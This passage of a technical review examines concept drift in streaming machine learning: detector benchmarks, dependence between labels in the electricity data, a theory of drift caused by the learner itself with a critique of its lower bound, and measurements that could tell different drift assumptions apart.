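Much of this advantage comes from the forest being a stronger classifier, as Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge. The results are also weak evidence about the best window length. Keeping all the data worked better than using only the latest batch on eight streams, but on most of these the batch had just 50 examples, so a classifier trained on it had a large statistical error. Using only the latest batch worked better on both insect streams, with accuracy of 69.8% against 63.2% on the one known to contain abrupt drift and 58.4% against 55.0% on the one known to contain incremental drift.

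### Detectors on streams with known changes

Artificial streams have known change points. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, evaluated 15 methods on six artificial streams of 40,000 examples. Each stream changed three times, either at a single step or over 1,000 steps. They also used records of electricity prices and network intrusions. The table shows the average ranking score with a decision tree that grows as data arrive. Random guessing scores 0.5.

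| Method | Abrupt | Gradual | Real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector using Fisher's exact test | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Four other detectors that monitor errors | 0.58–0.63 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Six detectors that compare windows | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy Updated Ensemble | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The detector based on Fisher's test had a clear advantage only when changes were abrupt. On one abrupt stream it scored 0.78, while the other error monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.56, but on the gradual version of that stream it scored 0.49. Its advantage also depended on the data and the classifier. With naive Bayes on the intrusion data, it scored 0.38, while the other error monitors scored 0.80.

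The ensembles did much better on the artificial streams, but they also combine up to 15 models. Khan and Sadaoui did not test the same models without detection, so their results rank the methods but don't show how much detection contributes. They also scored only the predictions, although they knew the change points and could have counted missed changes, false alarms and delays.

### Whether the examples are independent

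Most of the bounds for random examples assume that they are independent once the sequence of distributions is fixed. *The Window Dilemma* includes a baseline that always predicts the previous label, and its results make this assumption doubtful for some streams. On the electricity data, the baseline is right 84.8% of the time. The more common label makes up about 57% of the data, so independent labels in these proportions would repeat only about 51% of the time. On a stream with ten equally common classes, the baseline is never right, although it would be right 10% of the time if the labels were independent.

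The electricity labels change every six or seven steps on average. If they came from a fixed two-state process with that switching rate, 2,900 labels would give about as precise an estimate of each label's share as 530 independent ones. A standard error calculated as if the labels were independent would then be too small by a factor of more than two.

Fast drift could produce the same labels without any dependence if label probabilities swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1 every few steps. A limit on the drift rate rules this out, so the test can reject the combination of independence and slow drift, but not independence alone.

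### Drift that the learner causes

A recommender system changes what people watch and then learns from what they watched. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) models this kind of feedback. In the model, the current distribution, the learner's action and outside influences determine the next distribution.

Zaichyk measures movement by Fisher-Rao distance, which gives more weight to changes that are easier to detect statistically. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this distance is the shift in the mean divided by the standard deviation. For a coin, the distance from 50% to 60% heads is 0.20 and the distance from 1% to 11% is 0.48, although the total-variation distance is 0.1 in both cases.

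The drift budget C sums two quantities over T steps. The first is how far the source would have moved at each step without the learner's action. The second is, to a first approximation, a constant times the extra movement that the action caused.

The main theorem compares the learner's average loss on the stream with the expected loss of the same predictors one step later. The expected gap is at most of order 1/√T + C/T, plus a term for the squared size of the actions. The examples need not be independent, as long as each one, given everything before it, comes from the current distribution. Earlier data and actions may have shaped that distribution.

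This gap measures how well a running score predicts the next step, not how good the predictor is. A learner that guesses yes/no labels at random always has an expected loss of 1/2, so drift adds nothing to its gap. The drift term is therefore proportional to the drift rate, whereas the excess error of a learner with noisy labels can grow as the cube root of the drift rate.

The drift rate is a property of the source when changes are fixed in advance, but when a learner's output affects later data, two learners that start from the same source can cause different amounts of drift. Some regret bounds also allow an adversary to react to the learner, but they measure the comparator's loss on the inputs and labels that actually occurred. A recommender that narrows its users' tastes could therefore have low regret, because the comparator is evaluated on the narrowed tastes too.

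Zaichyk also states a matching lower bound, that no estimate of the one-step-ahead loss can have worst-case error below order 1/√T + C/T. This can't be right when C/T is the larger term, though the upper bound still holds. One can score each predictor on the next example, which comes from the distribution that defines its one-step-ahead loss. For bounded losses, the average of these scores is accurate to order 1/√T however fast the source changes. The proof of the lower bound relies on exponentially many sources whose average losses all differ by a fixed share of the possible range, but only a fixed number of values in that range can be that far apart.

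In simulations where the movement was known, the gap grew with both outside drift and feedback. With a small neural network, a linear formula in 1/√T and these two kinds of drift explained about 78% of the variation in the gap.

Losses alone don't show how fast a source is moving. In Zaichyk's example, a value alternates between A and −A. A predictor that repeats the last value has a squared error of 4A² at every step, and this constant loss doesn't show that always predicting 0 would reduce the error to A². Zaichyk proposes estimating movement from windows of observed data, but a coarse measurement can miss most of it. In one simulation, three monitoring methods detected 76%, 55% and 33% of the true movement. The theory also requires the distribution to vary smoothly, and abrupt changes may violate this requirement.

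### Measurements that would tell the assumptions apart

The most useful measurement is a table showing how well a model trained on each single period performs on every other period. *Drift Happens* comes close, but its models train on all earlier periods together, so a returning source would be hard to see. Each period needs enough examples, because even with 1,000 examples and a class of VC dimension 10, chance alone produces differences of about 0.1, ignoring constants. Shortening the periods then helps to separate drift from jumps.

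| Source | Difference between two periods | With periods a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, steady drift | grows with the time between them | neighbours differ a tenth as much |
| Rare jumps | near zero unless a jump lies between them | the full difference remains across each jump |
| A few returning distributions | near zero again when a source returns | the full difference remains across each switch |

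Other measurements can identify the cause of drift. Relabelling a fixed set of old inputs shows whether the labelling rule has changed. Keeping a random group of users away from the learner's recommendations shows how much of the drift the learner causes, as long as these users and the others don't influence each other.

One example per time step isn't enough for any of these comparisons without a further assumption about the drift, because it can't distinguish Helmbold and Long's coin-flipping adversary from a fixed fair coin. A second independent example at each step quickly tells them apart. Two labels from the same step always agree under the adversary but only half the time under the fair coin, so the chance that the fair coin's pairs all agree for 20 steps is about one in a million.

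One can also use pairs to measure average movement without estimating any single distribution. To do this, one subtracts the share of neighbouring-step pairs that agree from the share of same-step pairs that agree, and doubles the result. Over a long run of independent draws, this gives the average squared difference between consecutive distributions, summed over the labels. This average is 1 for the adversary and 0 for the fair coin.

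For a drift of 0.00001 per step, this average is far too small to measure between neighbouring steps. Between steps 10,000 apart it can reach 0.02, which takes tens of thousands of pairs to detect reliably. If the drift is known to be slow, neighbouring examples can replace the second example at each step, but this relies on slow drift without testing for it.
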